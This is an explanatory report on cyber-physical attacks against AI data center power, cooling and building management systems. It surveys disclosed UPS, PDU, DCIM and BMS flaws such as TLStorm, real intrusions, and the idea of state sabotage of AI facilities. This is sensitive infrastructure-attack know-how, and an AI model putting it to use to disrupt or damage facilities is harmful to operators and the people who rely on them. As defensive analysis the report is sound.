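# Cyber-physical attacks on data center power, cooling and building management systems

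## How an AI data center is powered, cooled and controlled

A data center is a building full of computers and the electrical and mechanical equipment that keeps them running. An AI data center holds mostly accelerators, the chips (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs) that train and run AI models. Small networked computers open valves, set pump speeds, move load from one power source to another and raise alarms. Engineers call this control equipment operational technology (OT), as opposed to the information technology (IT) that handles data. In a cyber-physical attack on a data center, the attacker uses the OT to send commands to power, cooling or safety equipment, so the servers lose electricity or overheat even though nobody has broken into them.

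Whether a remote attacker could shut down an AI data center or ruin its accelerators depends on how its power, cooling and control equipment is connected and who can send it commands. This operational technology (OT) is often less well protected than the servers it supports. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) attributes this to designers historically putting reliability and safety first, and to operators coming to rely on a "walled garden" of firewalls and separate networks around devices with little security of their own.

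### From the grid to the chip

*Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026) describes the power path in a generic design from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. A utility substation feeds large transformers, which lower the voltage. Switchgear (banks of breakers and disconnecting switches) splits the supply among feeders, and each feeder runs to a "power pod", a block of equipment that serves one part of the site. Inside the pod, a second transformer lowers the voltage again, and a transfer switch selects either the grid or a standby generator. The power then passes to the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries or flywheel carry the load between a grid failure and the start of the generator. Power distribution units (PDUs) then divide the power among the racks. Outlets on networked PDUs can be switched remotely.

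The Argonne design for 100 megawatts of computing has 40 pods, with a total of 40 generators, 160 UPS modules and 480 PDUs. These are planning estimates, and real sites differ. If each of those units has a network connection, the design has 680 controllable devices, not counting the cooling plant.

Data centers reduce the voltage in stages between the grid and the chip. Zheng, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers*, simulate a 100-megawatt site that takes power at 345 kilovolts, steps it down to 34.5 kilovolts and delivers it to the load at 480 volts. Power supplies in the racks convert this to direct current, conventionally at 48 volts, and converters beside the chip reduce it to about one volt. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *From Grid to Chip*, explain why the 48-volt stage is being phased out.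 Current equals power divided by voltage, so a one-megawatt rack would draw roughly 20,000 amperes at 48 volts, but 1,250 at 800 volts, the level designers now favor.

Software in a UPS controls how power reaches the load. In the model of Zheng and colleagues, grid power normally bypasses the electronics ("eco mode"). When the voltage sags, the UPS steadies it by converting the incoming power to direct current and back. In a severe disturbance, it switches to battery, in some cases after only 20 milliseconds. According to *Comparison of Open-Source PSCAD EMT Models for Large-Scale AI Data Centers* (2026), the most common layout is a central UPS that serves many racks, and one alternative is to put batteries inside the racks. With rack batteries, a single failure affects less equipment, but identical units throughout a hall would share the same software flaws.

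In this model, chillers and cooling towers run on grid power without UPS backup, and protective relays disconnect their motors when the voltage collapses. Of the cooling equipment, only the fans that move air through the hall can switch to the UPS. During a power cut, the computers keep producing heat while the machines that remove most of it are off.

### From the chip back to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) reports that air-cooled racks run at 7 to 10 kilowatts, while AI racks reach 30 to 100 kilowatts or more. It describes direct-to-chip liquid cooling as the industry standard for these AI racks.

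Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, recommends following the heat to understand a cooling system. The chip's heat first enters a cold plate, an attached block with liquid flowing through it. The liquid, usually treated water or a mix of water and glycol, carries the heat to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which contains pumps, controls and a heat exchanger. The heat exchanger transfers the heat to the building's water loop without mixing the two liquids. In a conventional plant, a large refrigeration machine called a chiller cools the building water and moves the heat into a third loop. That loop runs to an outdoor cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and the passing air carries the heat away.

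Some newer designs have no chiller. Masanet estimates that if the chips tolerate coolant at 45 °C, a "dry" cooler, which blows outside air over a heat exchanger, is enough in weather of up to about 40 °C. This removes one large machine that an attacker could switch off, but the pumps remain. Water at 45 °C also starts 28 degrees closer to any given temperature limit than water at 17 °C, the coolest class in the industry guidelines that Ko and colleagues use. The starting temperature helps determine the thermal ride-through, which is how long equipment can keep running after cooling stops before it reaches a limit.

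Air cooling matters even in a liquid-cooled hall because cold plates cover only the hottest components. Ko and colleagues assume in their example that 5 percent of the processors' heat escapes into the room. For a 100-kilowatt rack, that is 5 kilowatts, at least half the heat an entire air-cooled rack gives off.

### What redundancy protects against

Data center operators expect machines to fail, so they keep spares running. Engineers write N for the number of units needed to carry the full load. An N+1 design has one extra unit, and a 2N design duplicates the whole set, so a hall that needs four chillers would have five under N+1 or eight under 2N. Abudyak, Alizadeh and Sun (2026) report in *Mitigating Data Centers Load Risks and Enabling Grid Support Functions* that very large sites generally use N+1 for grid supply and generators and 2N for UPS and distribution. Challa and colleagues add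 that one duplicated component is little proof of redundancy, which has to hold along the entire path.

The Uptime Institute (2021), which certifies data centers, grades sites from Tier I to Tier IV. At Tier IV, "individual equipment failures or distribution path interruptions" do not affect the computers, but the grade does not guarantee this when several failures happen at once.

Duplication works because unrelated machines seldom fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two power paths has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and that losing both causes an outage. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If instead one failure in ten has a cause common to both paths, such as a software fault, the shared causes alone contribute 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, and the total risk is about eleven times higher than with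 independent failures. Engineers call failures with a shared cause common-mode failures. An attacker who can send the same "off" command to both paths can shut them down together, so the second path gives no protection against that attack.

Cooling plants commonly have a central controller that could send such a command. In *Data Center Controls Reliability*, Stein and Gill (2018) write that cooling units typically ran independently twenty years earlier, but that designers now tend to save energy by having one controller send the same fan speed to every air handler. Stein and Gill, who are consulting engineers, say that in their experience poor controls cause more major cooling failures than broken machinery does. Their judgment concerns accidents and isn't based on a count, but it also suggests that the controls are a weak point. Siemens, which sells automation equipment, likewise writes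 that the control layer "often lacks redundancy".

Stein and Gill recommend either redundant central controllers or air handlers that fall back on safe local settings. Both remedies help when a controller fails, but it is much less clear that they help when a working controller sends a valid but harmful command. A backup with the same firmware and password also has the same weakness. Claroty's *State of CPS Security*, a report from a company that sells OT security, makes this point about backup hardware in data centers generally.

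Redundancy gives some protection against attackers. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, notes in its guidance on redundant processors and memory that an adversary may attack all the copies at once, but that this is harder than attacking one. The same reasoning applies to a building. If the two power paths have separate control networks, or equipment from different makers, an intruder has to succeed twice. How much protection a 2N design gives therefore depends on how separate its controls are, which can't be determined from the number of machines.

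### The controls

In one type of control loop, a sensor measures the temperature of the water leaving a chiller. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, compares the reading with a target value, called the setpoint, and adjusts a valve or pump to bring the temperature to that value. Staff use the building management system (BMS), which supervises many such loops, to monitor cooling, ventilation, power and alarms and to change setpoints. Data center infrastructure management (DCIM) software gathers data from power and cooling equipment, including PDUs, and can often send commands back.

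Engineers often sort these layers with the Purdue model, a scheme from the 1990s for industrial networks. Applied to a data center, it looks roughly like this:

| Level | Function | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Sensing and moving | Temperature probes, valves, breakers, fan motors |
| 1 | Direct control | PLCs, controllers inside chillers, CDUs and UPS units |
| 2 | Supervision | Operator screens, engineering workstations |
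| 3 | Site operations | BMS and DCIM servers |
| 4–5 | Business IT | Office computers, email, cloud services |

The model calls for a guarded boundary between levels 3 and 4, but actual networks are less clearly divided. ITPro's *Cybersecurity Guidance for Data Center Power and Cooling Infrastructure Systems* describes monitoring networks that extend to corporate systems, mobile devices and outside cloud services. At level 0, sensors and actuators often have neither authentication nor logs, according to Data Center Post's *Closing the Cyber-Physical Gap in Data Center Security*, an article by a sales executive who argues for more monitoring at that level. Someone who alters the control logic can therefore leave the operators' screens looking normal.

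Much of the traffic uses two old protocols, Modbus and BACnet. In Modbus, which dates from 1979, each device keeps a table of numbered registers, and a message contains little more than the device's address, an instruction to read or write, a register number and a value. The original format has no field for a password or signature. BACnet, a building-automation standard from the 1990s, represents equipment as objects, such as a temperature input or a fan output, with properties that other devices can read or change. In their original forms, neither protocol checks who sent a command, and Claroty adds that both transmit in readable text.

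This was a reasonable choice when the wire ran through a locked plant room and anyone connected to it had a reason to be there. The same messages now travel over ordinary internet-style networks, where authentication and integrity protection are still limited, as *Data4Cyber* (2026) notes of electricity distribution equipment. Liquid cooling equipment uses the same protocols. A product notice in the trade magazine Mission Critical, *Coolant Distribution Unit (CDU)*, advertises compatibility with both Modbus and BACnet. A newer variant, BACnet Secure Connect, verifies devices, but older equipment stays in service for a long time.

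The Niagara Framework, made by the Honeywell subsidiary Tridium, often sits above such devices. It translates BACnet, Modbus and other protocols into a common model, so that staff can run equipment from many makers through one interface. Niagara requires users to log in, but the older devices beneath it carry out any command it sends without checking who issued it, so a stolen password or a flaw in the login can give an intruder control of everything connected to it.

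### Ways in, and what can follow

The simplest route for an attacker is through a controller with its own address on the public internet. This is uncommon inside large facilities, and Claroty considers indirect routes more serious. In its sample of power, cooling and related devices, 0.4 percent were directly online, but 18 percent were "one hop" from a system with a risky connection. One hop means that the two systems communicate, which does not show that an attacker could move from one to the other.

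Attacks that reach the control systems usually begin on the IT network. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) lists phishing, software exploits, compromised suppliers and exposed remote access as first steps, after which weak authentication and insecure protocols let the intruder spread. Outside firms also maintain chillers and UPS units through remote connections, and a firm with many customers may hold credentials for many sites.

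Insiders need none of this, and the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that they could use their authorized access to sabotage hardware or software. It is hard to say how common this threat is. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) cites a survey in which more than half of data center professionals named human threats as their biggest security risk, but the question did not separate employees from outsiders.

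An intruder who gets through can cause a loss of visibility, an outage or physical damage, which differ greatly in severity. In a loss of visibility, the machines keep running, but operators can't see the true state of the plant because their screens are dark or wrong. In an outage, the computers stop until staff restore power, cooling or controls. Physical damage requires equipment to be repaired or replaced. A harmful command may well end in an outage rather than physical damage, because an overheating accelerator slows down and then switches off. The circuits that trigger this protective shutdown are in the server, outside the BMS.

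Security vendors tend not to distinguish between shutting equipment down and damaging it. Claroty writes that an attacker who reaches the PDUs could shut down racks or cause "systemic hardware damage", yet gives no example of the damage. Damage can take longer to recover from than a shutdown, and a ruined transformer could leave a hall of undamaged accelerators idle until it is replaced. Challa and colleagues list large transformers, switchgear and standby generators among the items with long manufacturing lead times. Song and colleagues, citing the International Energy Agency, report that the wait for large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024.

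### Why AI facilities come up as sabotage targets

Part of the interest in such attacks comes from an argument about deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue that a state close to building AI far more capable than people would endanger everyone if it lost control of that AI, and would threaten its rivals' survival if it kept control. Wildeford's summary of the reasoning, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is that an initial lead would help the state build still stronger AI, better cyber weapons and a faster military research program. Rivals therefore have a motive in either case to threaten sabotage, from covert interference with training runs to physical destruction of the infrastructure. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and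 believe it could be stable if states maintain it with care, but Wildeford doubts that it would work.

The importance of an attack through facility controls depends largely on how long it would delay a project. Training runs regularly save checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which work can resume. Abudyak and colleagues describe a site's power demand dropping each time the GPUs pause to save one. A single outage therefore sets training back by the work done since the last checkpoint plus the time to restart. Bloomberg Government's claim that even the slightest disruption can have long-term consequences for training seems too strong. To delay a rival by months, a saboteur would have to cause outages repeatedly or destroy equipment that takes months to replace.

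States can also attack data centers physically. Bloomberg Government reports that drones struck Amazon Web Services data centers in the Middle East in March 2026 and caused temporary outages. An intrusion into the cooling controls is less certain to cause damage than a drone strike, but it is easier to deny, at least while the failure looks like an ordinary breakdown.

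## TLStorm and other flaws in UPS units, power strips and management software

Cutting the power is the most direct way to stop a data center, and a networked UPS gives an intruder one way to do it. The best-documented flaws in such equipment are the three known as TLStorm, which affect the Smart-UPS range from APC, a subsidiary of Schneider Electric. Armis, a company that sells software for finding and monitoring networked devices, announced them in March 2022. Its researchers used them in a laboratory to take over a unit remotely and make it smoke.

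### The flaws in the Smart-UPS

Newer Smart-UPS models connect automatically to a Schneider Electric cloud service that lets owners monitor and update them. TLS (Transport Layer Security), the encryption that also protects web traffic, keeps the messages on this link private and verifies that the machine at the other end belongs to Schneider. APC used another company's software library for TLS. According to the library's manual, developers should close the connection when an error occurs, but APC's code ignored some errors and kept the connection open.

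This mistake led to two of the flaws. One is an authentication bypass, which let an attacker pose as Schneider's cloud service. The other is a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a region of memory than fits there, and an attacker may be able to use the excess to run their own code. Exploiting either flaw requires no password or action by the owner.

The remaining flaw concerns firmware, the software that runs inside the device. APC encrypted its firmware files but didn't add a digital signature, which would show who made them. All units of the same model shared one key that both encrypted and decrypted the files, so anyone who extracted it from one unit could make a file that the others would accept as genuine. Signing firmware requires a secret key that stays with the manufacturer, so an attacker can't find it by taking a device apart.

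The flaws are most serious in combination, because an attacker who poses as the cloud service can deliver malicious firmware as an ordinary update. However, *A set of critical vulnerabilities in Smart-UPS devices* (Sarel and Levy, 2022), presented for Armis at the Black Hat Asia security conference, describes a scenario in which the attacker must first divert the unit's connection from Schneider's server to another machine. The two TLS flaws affect only models with the cloud feature. Almost the whole Smart-UPS range had the firmware flaw, but older units take updates over the local network or from a USB drive, so the attacker would need a foothold inside the site.

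### How software made a UPS smoke

A UPS running on battery converts direct current into alternating current using electronic switches that open and close in a timed pattern. In the Smart-UPS, the firmware sets this pattern. Sarel and Levy found that someone who replaces the firmware can switch off the output, permanently disable the unit or change the waveform, the shape of the alternating voltage that the connected equipment receives.

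They then tried to damage the unit itself. Their first idea was to short-circuit the battery, but a protective circuit in the hardware prevented it. Misusing the same switches in another way bypassed the protection and sent very large currents through a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, and the capacitor overheated. Armis says it set the unit on fire over the network.

Schneider Electric says in its advisory on the flaws, *SEVD-2022-067-02* (2022), that its UPS units comply with safety standards such as UL 1778, and that the safety tests include deliberately making components fail. Such testing may be why the short circuit didn't work. But a test with a broken component doesn't necessarily show what happens when hostile software uses working components in ways their designers never intended, and the overheated capacitor suggests that the tests missed such a case.

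Armis demonstrated damage only to the UPS. Armis says an attacker could also damage equipment connected to it, and a distorted waveform is a plausible way to do so. However, a server's power supply converts the current before it reaches the chips. Armis describes no test on a server or an accelerator, so damage to the computers remains an inference.

Armis had reported the flaws to Schneider in October 2021, and Schneider published its advisory on the day of the announcement. Its updates fixed the two TLS flaws. For the firmware flaw, Schneider offered only a "partial remediation", which lowered the risk without removing it. The update also stopped owners from installing later firmware through the unit's network card, a function Schneider said it would restore. It planned no fix for models it had already phased out, and advised customers to replace them. Mississippi ITS's *Multiple Vulnerabilities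 in Schneider Electric APC Smart-UPS Could Allow for Remote Code* (2022), a state government alert from the month of the announcement, recorded no reports of attackers using the flaws.

Armis advised owners to install the update, change default passwords and allow each UPS to communicate only with Schneider's cloud and a few management computers. The last measure depends on the security of the network equipment that enforces it. Armis later found similar misuse of the same TLS library in network switches from Aruba and Avaya. An attacker who took over one of those switches could cross between networks that were meant to be separate.

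### Why a small UPS is a poor guide to a large one

Armis reported that APC had sold more than 20 million UPS devices and estimated that almost eight in ten companies were exposed to TLStorm. A company presumably counts as exposed even if its only vulnerable unit is in an office closet, so the estimate is a poor measure of how much computing an attacker could stop.

A Smart-UPS typically serves a few servers or conventional racks. The Argonne design for 100 megawatts of computing has 160 UPS modules, each of which would carry 625 kilowatts if they shared the load equally. A single AI rack can draw more than most Smart-UPS units can supply. Taking over a Smart-UPS is therefore very unlikely to cut power to a hall full of accelerators.

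A small UPS could still matter in a large data center because it might keep a network switch, a PLC cabinet or a BMS workstation running. Armis lists OT environments among the places where these devices are used. If an intruder switched one off, the accelerators would keep their power, but the staff could lose the ability to monitor the plant. Continued cooling would then depend partly on the safe local settings that Stein and Gill recommend for air handlers.

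Facility-scale UPS units have different power electronics and their own protective equipment, so the capacitor result can't be assumed to apply to them. Their communications hardware is more like that of small units. In a notice about an earlier set of flaws, Schneider Electric (2020) lists the same generation of network card in both single-phase UPS models, which are usually small, and three-phase models, which are usually large, including the Smart-UPS, Symmetra and Galaxy ranges. A flaw in the card could therefore affect both server closets and data halls.

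### What an intruder can do from the network card

A UPS network card is a small computer that plugs into the UPS, passes commands to it and reports its condition. In *Cyber vulnerable Uninterruptible Power Supplies (UPSs) have caused physical damage to data centers* (Control Global, 2022), Joe Weiss, a consultant on control-system security, lists the commands that such cards accept, including those to shut down the UPS, schedule a shutdown and restart, and drain or disconnect the batteries. Someone who controls the card can misuse any of these commands and could probably falsify the readings that staff see.

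Commands to the batteries could be harder to notice than a shutdown. If an intruder disconnected the batteries and suppressed the alarm, the servers would run normally on grid power until the next disturbance. The servers would then lose power before the generators started, and the outage might look like an ordinary battery failure.

A controller inside the UPS, separate from the card and running its own firmware, normally operates the electronic switches that shape the output. An intruder on the card can therefore order a shutdown but can't easily produce the kind of overheating that Armis demonstrated. But if the card can install new firmware on the main controller, as some Smart-UPS cards could, and that firmware is unsigned, control of the card can lead to control of the power electronics. The intruder would still face breakers, fuses and other hardware limits, though Armis didn't test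 how well these hold up against hostile firmware in a facility-scale UPS.

More recent research on equipment from Vertiv, a large supplier to data centers, covers only the network card. Claroty's *Attacking UPS Network Cards to Take Down Data Centers* describes two flaws in the Liebert IS-UNITY and RDU101 cards. The first, an authentication bypass, let the researchers set a new password and log in to the card's management page. The second, a buffer overflow, requires a login, which the bypass provides, and could let an attacker run code on the card. Both flaws scored 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale that rates a flaw's severity but not how likely anyone is to use it.

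The management page has a command to turn off the UPS output, and Claroty concludes that the bypass could affect an entire data center. The project's budget didn't cover a UPS, so the researchers bought a second-hand card, powered it from a laboratory supply and logged in. Claroty writes that it was "able to shut off connected devices", but the test it describes had no UPS attached, so it showed only that the researchers could access the command.

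A UPS would very probably have carried out a command to turn off its output, since that is one of its normal functions. Shutting down a whole hall is much harder because the intruder would have to reach the cards of enough modules to overcome the redundancy. If all the cards were the same model, though, this might mostly mean repeating one attack.

Vertiv released corrected firmware, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had received no reports of attacks using the flaws when it issued its advisory, *ICSA-25-140-10* (2025). Claroty published its detailed account about a year later. Some press coverage blurred the difference between research and attack. TechRadar headlined its June 2026 article about Claroty's research, *A single cyber incident can lead to physical disruption, create safety hazards*, with the claim that hackers are already targeting critical power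 devices.

Weak protection of firmware updates also persists. According to *CVE-2026-22613*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, one way of updating Eaton's Network M3 card did not properly check the identity of the server supplying the firmware. An attacker positioned between the card and the server could have interfered with the update. Eaton has fixed the flaw, which resembles the identity problem found four years earlier in TLStorm, which affected another manufacturer's products.

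### Networked power strips

Turning off a rack through a networked PDU is simpler than overheating a UPS, because anyone with administrator access can switch off the outlets.

In August 2023, the security company Trellix reported nine flaws in two power-management products. Its report, *The Threat Lurking in Data Centers*, describes five in Dataprobe's iBoot PDU and four in CyberPower's DCIM platform, PowerPanel Enterprise. Both products had authentication bypasses, hard-coded credentials (passwords or keys built into the software) and a command-injection flaw, in which the software runs text from a user as an operating-system command. The iBoot also had a memory error that an attacker could use to make the device stop working.

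The command-injection flaws require a login, but an outsider who combined them with an authentication bypass could gain full control of the product. The attacker could then turn outlets on or off, or use the device to reach other systems on the network.

Trellix claims that attackers could cause disruption "for days at a time" by cutting power in dozens of data centers, and that manipulating the power could damage hardware. The first claim is plausible only if the attacker can keep operators from regaining control, because otherwise staff can restore power at the device or move the servers to another supply. Trellix describes no experiment or damaged equipment to support the second claim. It also writes that companies use DCIM platforms like PowerPanel in everything from small server rooms to shared data centers. It mentions Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but doesn't show that any of the three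 runs its accelerators behind either product.

The iBoot seems to pose a smaller risk to large data halls, given how customers use it. Trellix says customers have thousands of the devices, for tasks that include digital signage, telecommunications and managing remote sites. It cites a 2021 count by Censys, a company that maps internet-connected systems, of more than 750 units reachable from the internet. Dataprobe and CyberPower had released fixes by the time Trellix published its findings, and Trellix had found no sign that attackers had used the flaws.

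Owners of some Tripp Lite equipment can't expect a similar fix. In July 2026, the technology services firm ivision disclosed three flaws in firmware that runs on power strips, UPS units and sensors that Eaton sells under that brand. ivision's *Three Steps To Unauthenticated Root on Eaton / Tripp Lite PowerAlert Device Manager Firmware* explains that an outsider who can reach a device's management page could combine the flaws to take complete control of it. The researchers tested a PDU and expect the same flaws in other products that use the firmware.

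They had told Eaton about the problem in January. Eaton ended support for the firmware on March 31, about ten weeks later, and confirmed in July that it would not issue a patch. ivision recommends isolating the devices and eventually replacing them. Replacing a rack's power strip usually involves moving the servers to another supply, so a data center with hundreds of these strips could have to rely on the surrounding network for protection for years.

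### Why DCIM software concentrates the risk

An intruder who breaks into one power strip can turn off the equipment connected to it. An intruder who breaks into the DCIM software may be able to control every strip in the building. Operators use this software to avoid logging in to each device separately, and Trellix describes CyberPower's platform as a single source of information and control. A large site could have thousands of controllable devices once rack-level equipment is included, and one administrator's password may be enough to send commands to all of them.

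Redundant power paths give little protection if the same server controls both. The software may also store credentials for the devices it manages, so changing the DCIM password after a break-in may not be enough. Trellix therefore advises owners of the affected products to change all account passwords and revoke any sensitive information stored on the systems.

How much an intruder could do depends on the installation. Some operators use DCIM only to gather readings, not to switch anything, so a flaw in the server is mainly a risk to information. Others could let it control only one power path, or require a second person to approve commands that affect many racks. The severity score for a DCIM flaw can't capture these differences because it measures the effect on the software, not on the equipment the software controls at a particular site.

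Schneider's Data Center Expert, a widely sold monitoring platform, shows how hard it is to judge such flaws by their severity scores. CISA's *Schneider Electric EcoStruxture IT Data Center Expert* (2025) lists six flaws that the security firm KoreLogic found. The worst scored 10.0, the highest possible, because an outsider could run code on the server without logging in. But the attack works only if the owner has turned on an unencrypted web connection that is off by default. Several others require a privileged account or access to the server's console. Schneider fixed all six in version 9.0, and CISA knew of no attacks that used them.

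Researchers have since found more flaws in the same product:

| Disclosed | What the flaw allows | Access the attacker needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Running code on the server through a hard-coded password | A login |
| June 2026 | Reading files on the server | A user account |
| September 2026 | Running commands and reading server data | A privileged account |

Zero Day Initiative, which buys information about flaws and reports them to manufacturers, describes the March flaw in *Schneider Electric EcoStruxure Data Center Expert Hard-coded Password Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). NVD's *CVE-2026-8045* (2026) records the June flaw. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19233* (2026) records the September flaw and shows that it was not on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

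A login requirement provides some protection, but not much. Trellix reports that intruders attacking cloud infrastructure use valid accounts more than twice as often as any other technique. Someone who steals an administrator's password for a DCIM server may not need a flaw, because the account can already send commands. The flaws matter most when they give an ordinary user control of the server or let an attacker bypass the login.

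Schneider isn't the only vendor to have handled passwords poorly. GCVE's *CVE-2025-66237* (2025) describes default and hard-coded credentials in dcTrack, Sunbird's DCIM platform, that an attacker could use to administer its database or run commands on the server. The entry's December 2025 assessment records no exploitation.

### Evidence of real attacks

On March 29, 2022, three weeks after the TLStorm announcement, CISA and the US Department of Energy warned that they knew of attackers gaining access to a variety of internet-connected UPS devices. The attackers often used unchanged default usernames and passwords, according to CISA's *Mitigating Attacks Against Uninterruptible Power Supply Devices* (2022), which does not mention TLStorm. Its main advice was to take management pages off the internet immediately, which would also protect against undiscovered flaws.

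The warning identifies no victims and doesn't say whether the intruders switched anything off. It also covers devices that support anything from a few servers to an entire data center, so it doesn't show that anyone had reached a large facility's main UPS. Intruders had already used UPS units to interfere with backup power to grid operators' control centers in the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, but those control centers were not commercial data centers.

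Weiss suggests that the record may be longer. His main example is a major outage at a European data center in May 2017, which he later identified as a British Airways outage in *Data centers have been damaged and they are not being adequately cyber secured*, published by Control Global. In his account, the UPS shut off power to the whole facility and then came back on in an uncontrolled way, so that servers designed for 240 volts received 480 and were physically damaged. If he is right about the voltages, a badly handled UPS can destroy computers as well as interrupt them. He offers no evidence that an intruder was responsible. He argues that control systems keep too few records for investigators to settle such questions. That is a fair complaint, but missing records don't make an attack more likely than an accident.

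The evidence of attacks on DCIM software is firmer. In 2026, VulnCheck, a company that sells information about exploited flaws, reported the first attacks using two flaws in openDCIM, a free platform. CIRCL, a computer security response center in Luxembourg, reproduces the report in its database. The attacks came from a single Chinese internet address, which doesn't establish who was behind them. The attacker appeared to search for vulnerable installations automatically, using a customized AI tool for finding flaws. The attacker then left a hidden program for later access.

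VulnCheck saw the attacks on its own decoy systems, so the report shows that someone was looking for openDCIM servers, but not that they had entered a working data center. One of the flaws was published on February 27, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-28517* (2026), and the attacks began within months. The consequences for power are probably limited, because openDCIM's developers call it an inventory application, according to releasealert.dev's *CVE-2026-28516*. A saboteur could find a list of server locations useful but couldn't use it to turn a server off.

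*Behind the Power Outage*, published by the security company Symantec in November 2026, describes an intrusion into an organization through PowerPanel Business, CyberPower software that manages UPS devices. This product is separate from the Enterprise platform that Trellix studied. PowerPanel Business can run a program the owner chooses when the power fails, for example to shut down a server safely. The attacker used this feature to run their own programs on a domain controller, the server that checks logins across a Windows network, then stole its stored credentials and installed software to keep their access.

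Here the power software was a way into the IT network, the reverse of the route that most warnings about data centers describe. Armis had raised the same possibility for the Smart-UPS, as an entry point for ransomware. CISA had previously warned in *CyberPower PowerPanel business* about a hard-coded password and other flaws in the product, but fixing every flaw would still leave the software able to run a program when the power fails, because that is a legitimate function. Owners can reduce the danger by restricting access to the management page and by not giving UPS software high privileges on the servers that hold everyone's passwords.

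## Intrusions into building management systems

An intruder in the BMS can turn off the cooling while servers keep running, whereas an intruder in a UPS card can cut their power. Attackers and researchers have gained access to building management systems since at least 2012. The best-documented cases happened in offices, schools and a government building, most of which can go without heating or cooling for hours with little harm, so they are good evidence of how intruders get in but weaker evidence of what would happen in a hall full of accelerators.

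### Niagara controllers on the open internet

In early 2012, staff at a US state government facility found that someone had changed the settings of their heating and cooling system, leaving the building unusually warm. Control Global's *A case of misplaced ICS-CERT priorities* (2012) attributes this account to ICS-CERT, the government team that responded to attacks on industrial controls at the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS-CERT reports two hacks on building management systems* describes what is probably the same incident. The intruder got past weak login settings on a Niagara interface open to the internet, then changed the temperature setpoints. Neither account mentions damage, but the intruder did operate the building's equipment, which is rarer than only gaining access to it.

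Intruders also reached the heating and air-conditioning controls of a New Jersey company that year. They got in through a backdoor in older versions of Niagara, according to an FBI memo described in *Intruders hack industrial control system using backdoor exploit* (Goodin, 2012). *Hackers Use Backdoor to Break System* (Schneier, 2012) quotes the memo's statement that the backdoor required no password and gave the same access as the administrator's login.

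In the best-known case, from 2013, researchers Billy Rios and Terry McCorkle of the security company Cylance found a Niagara device at Google's Wharf 7 office in Sydney while looking for control systems exposed to the internet. Cylance's *Google's Buildings Hackable* (2013) explains that the device ran an outdated version of the software. A flaw let the researchers copy a file of weakly protected user passwords, from which they recovered the administrator's.

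Cylance researchers who gained access to the building management system at Google Australia's office could see a plan of the third floor with its water and air-conditioning systems, along with a panel of building controls. They didn't operate any of the controls, and wrote that they had been afraid to try a button whose function they didn't know. The headline of iTnews' *Researchers gain root to Google Australia's office system* describes greater access, since "root" means full control of the device's operating system. Cylance says it could have taken that control but did not. Google took the system offline after the researchers reported it.

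Google could have prevented this by installing security updates for the flaws, which Tridium had released in August 2012 and February 2013, according to CISA. Despite Google's strong IT security, nobody had installed them on the device at Wharf 7, which was also exposed to the internet. But Wharf 7 is an office, and Cylance did not show that the device had any connection to Google's data centers.

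### The KNX lockouts

In October 2021, a German engineering firm asked Limes Security, which specializes in industrial control systems, for help with an office building the firm had automated. The firm had lost contact with hundreds of light switches, motion detectors, shutter controllers and other devices. The building used KNX, a building-automation technology common in Europe. KNX has no central controller, so each device stores its own program and communicates directly with the others.

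Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021) reports that the attackers erased the programs from three-quarters of the devices, then set a password that stopped anyone from reloading them. The password is a KNX security feature meant to prevent unauthorized changes. The building's installers had evidently left it unset, so the attackers needed no software flaw for this step.

In *House of Br1cks*, Felix Eberstaller, who helped lead the investigation at Limes, lists the effects on the building. The occupants lost control of lighting, heating, ventilation and shutters, and a dentist's equipment stopped because it had no compressed air. For several weeks, staff turned the lights on by flipping the central circuit breakers. The manufacturers considered the devices unusable and recommended replacing them, at a cost of more than $100,000.

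Limes recovered the password from the memory of one device, and it worked on the others because the attackers had used the same one on every device. The engineering firm still had copies of the programs and had the building running again 30 minutes after entering the password. A different password on each device would have made recovery much harder.

Nobody knows who the attackers were or what they wanted. They left no ransom note, and the devices kept no logs. Without logs, it is also uncertain how they got in. Dark Reading states as fact that they entered through a connection left open to the internet, while Eberstaller calls this a theory. A second European firm contacted Limes in December 2021 about a similar lockout. The firm suspected that the attackers had used a temporary network gateway that builders forgot to remove after construction. An undated broadcast report, *Cyber crooks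 are hacking the lights and heating*, puts the number of affected buildings at 20 or more.

The manufacturer ABB told customers in *Setting or activating the BCU key by a "Cyber Attack"* (2022) never to connect a KNX installation to the internet without a VPN, an encrypted connection that requires a login. The KNX Association recommends that installers set the password on every project and give it to the building's owner, according to an advisory from CISA. Limes pointed out that electricians install these systems and may not know precautions that any IT department would consider obvious.

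KNX devices that run lights and shutters matter little to a data center, but an attacker who used the same method to erase and lock the controllers of a cooling plant could cause a long outage without damaging any pumps. The length of the outage would depend on whether the operator could run the plant by hand and whether it had spare controllers and copies of their programs. No one has documented such an attack on a data center.

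### When ransomware reaches the building

Attackers may be able to make a building unusable without operating its equipment. On October 17, 2026, criminals attacked the school district of Jerome, Idaho, with ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment. Dolan (2026) reports in *‘This is a terrorist crime’* that the district's heating and cooling, door locks, cameras and phones went down, and that the district closed its schools for two days for safety reasons.

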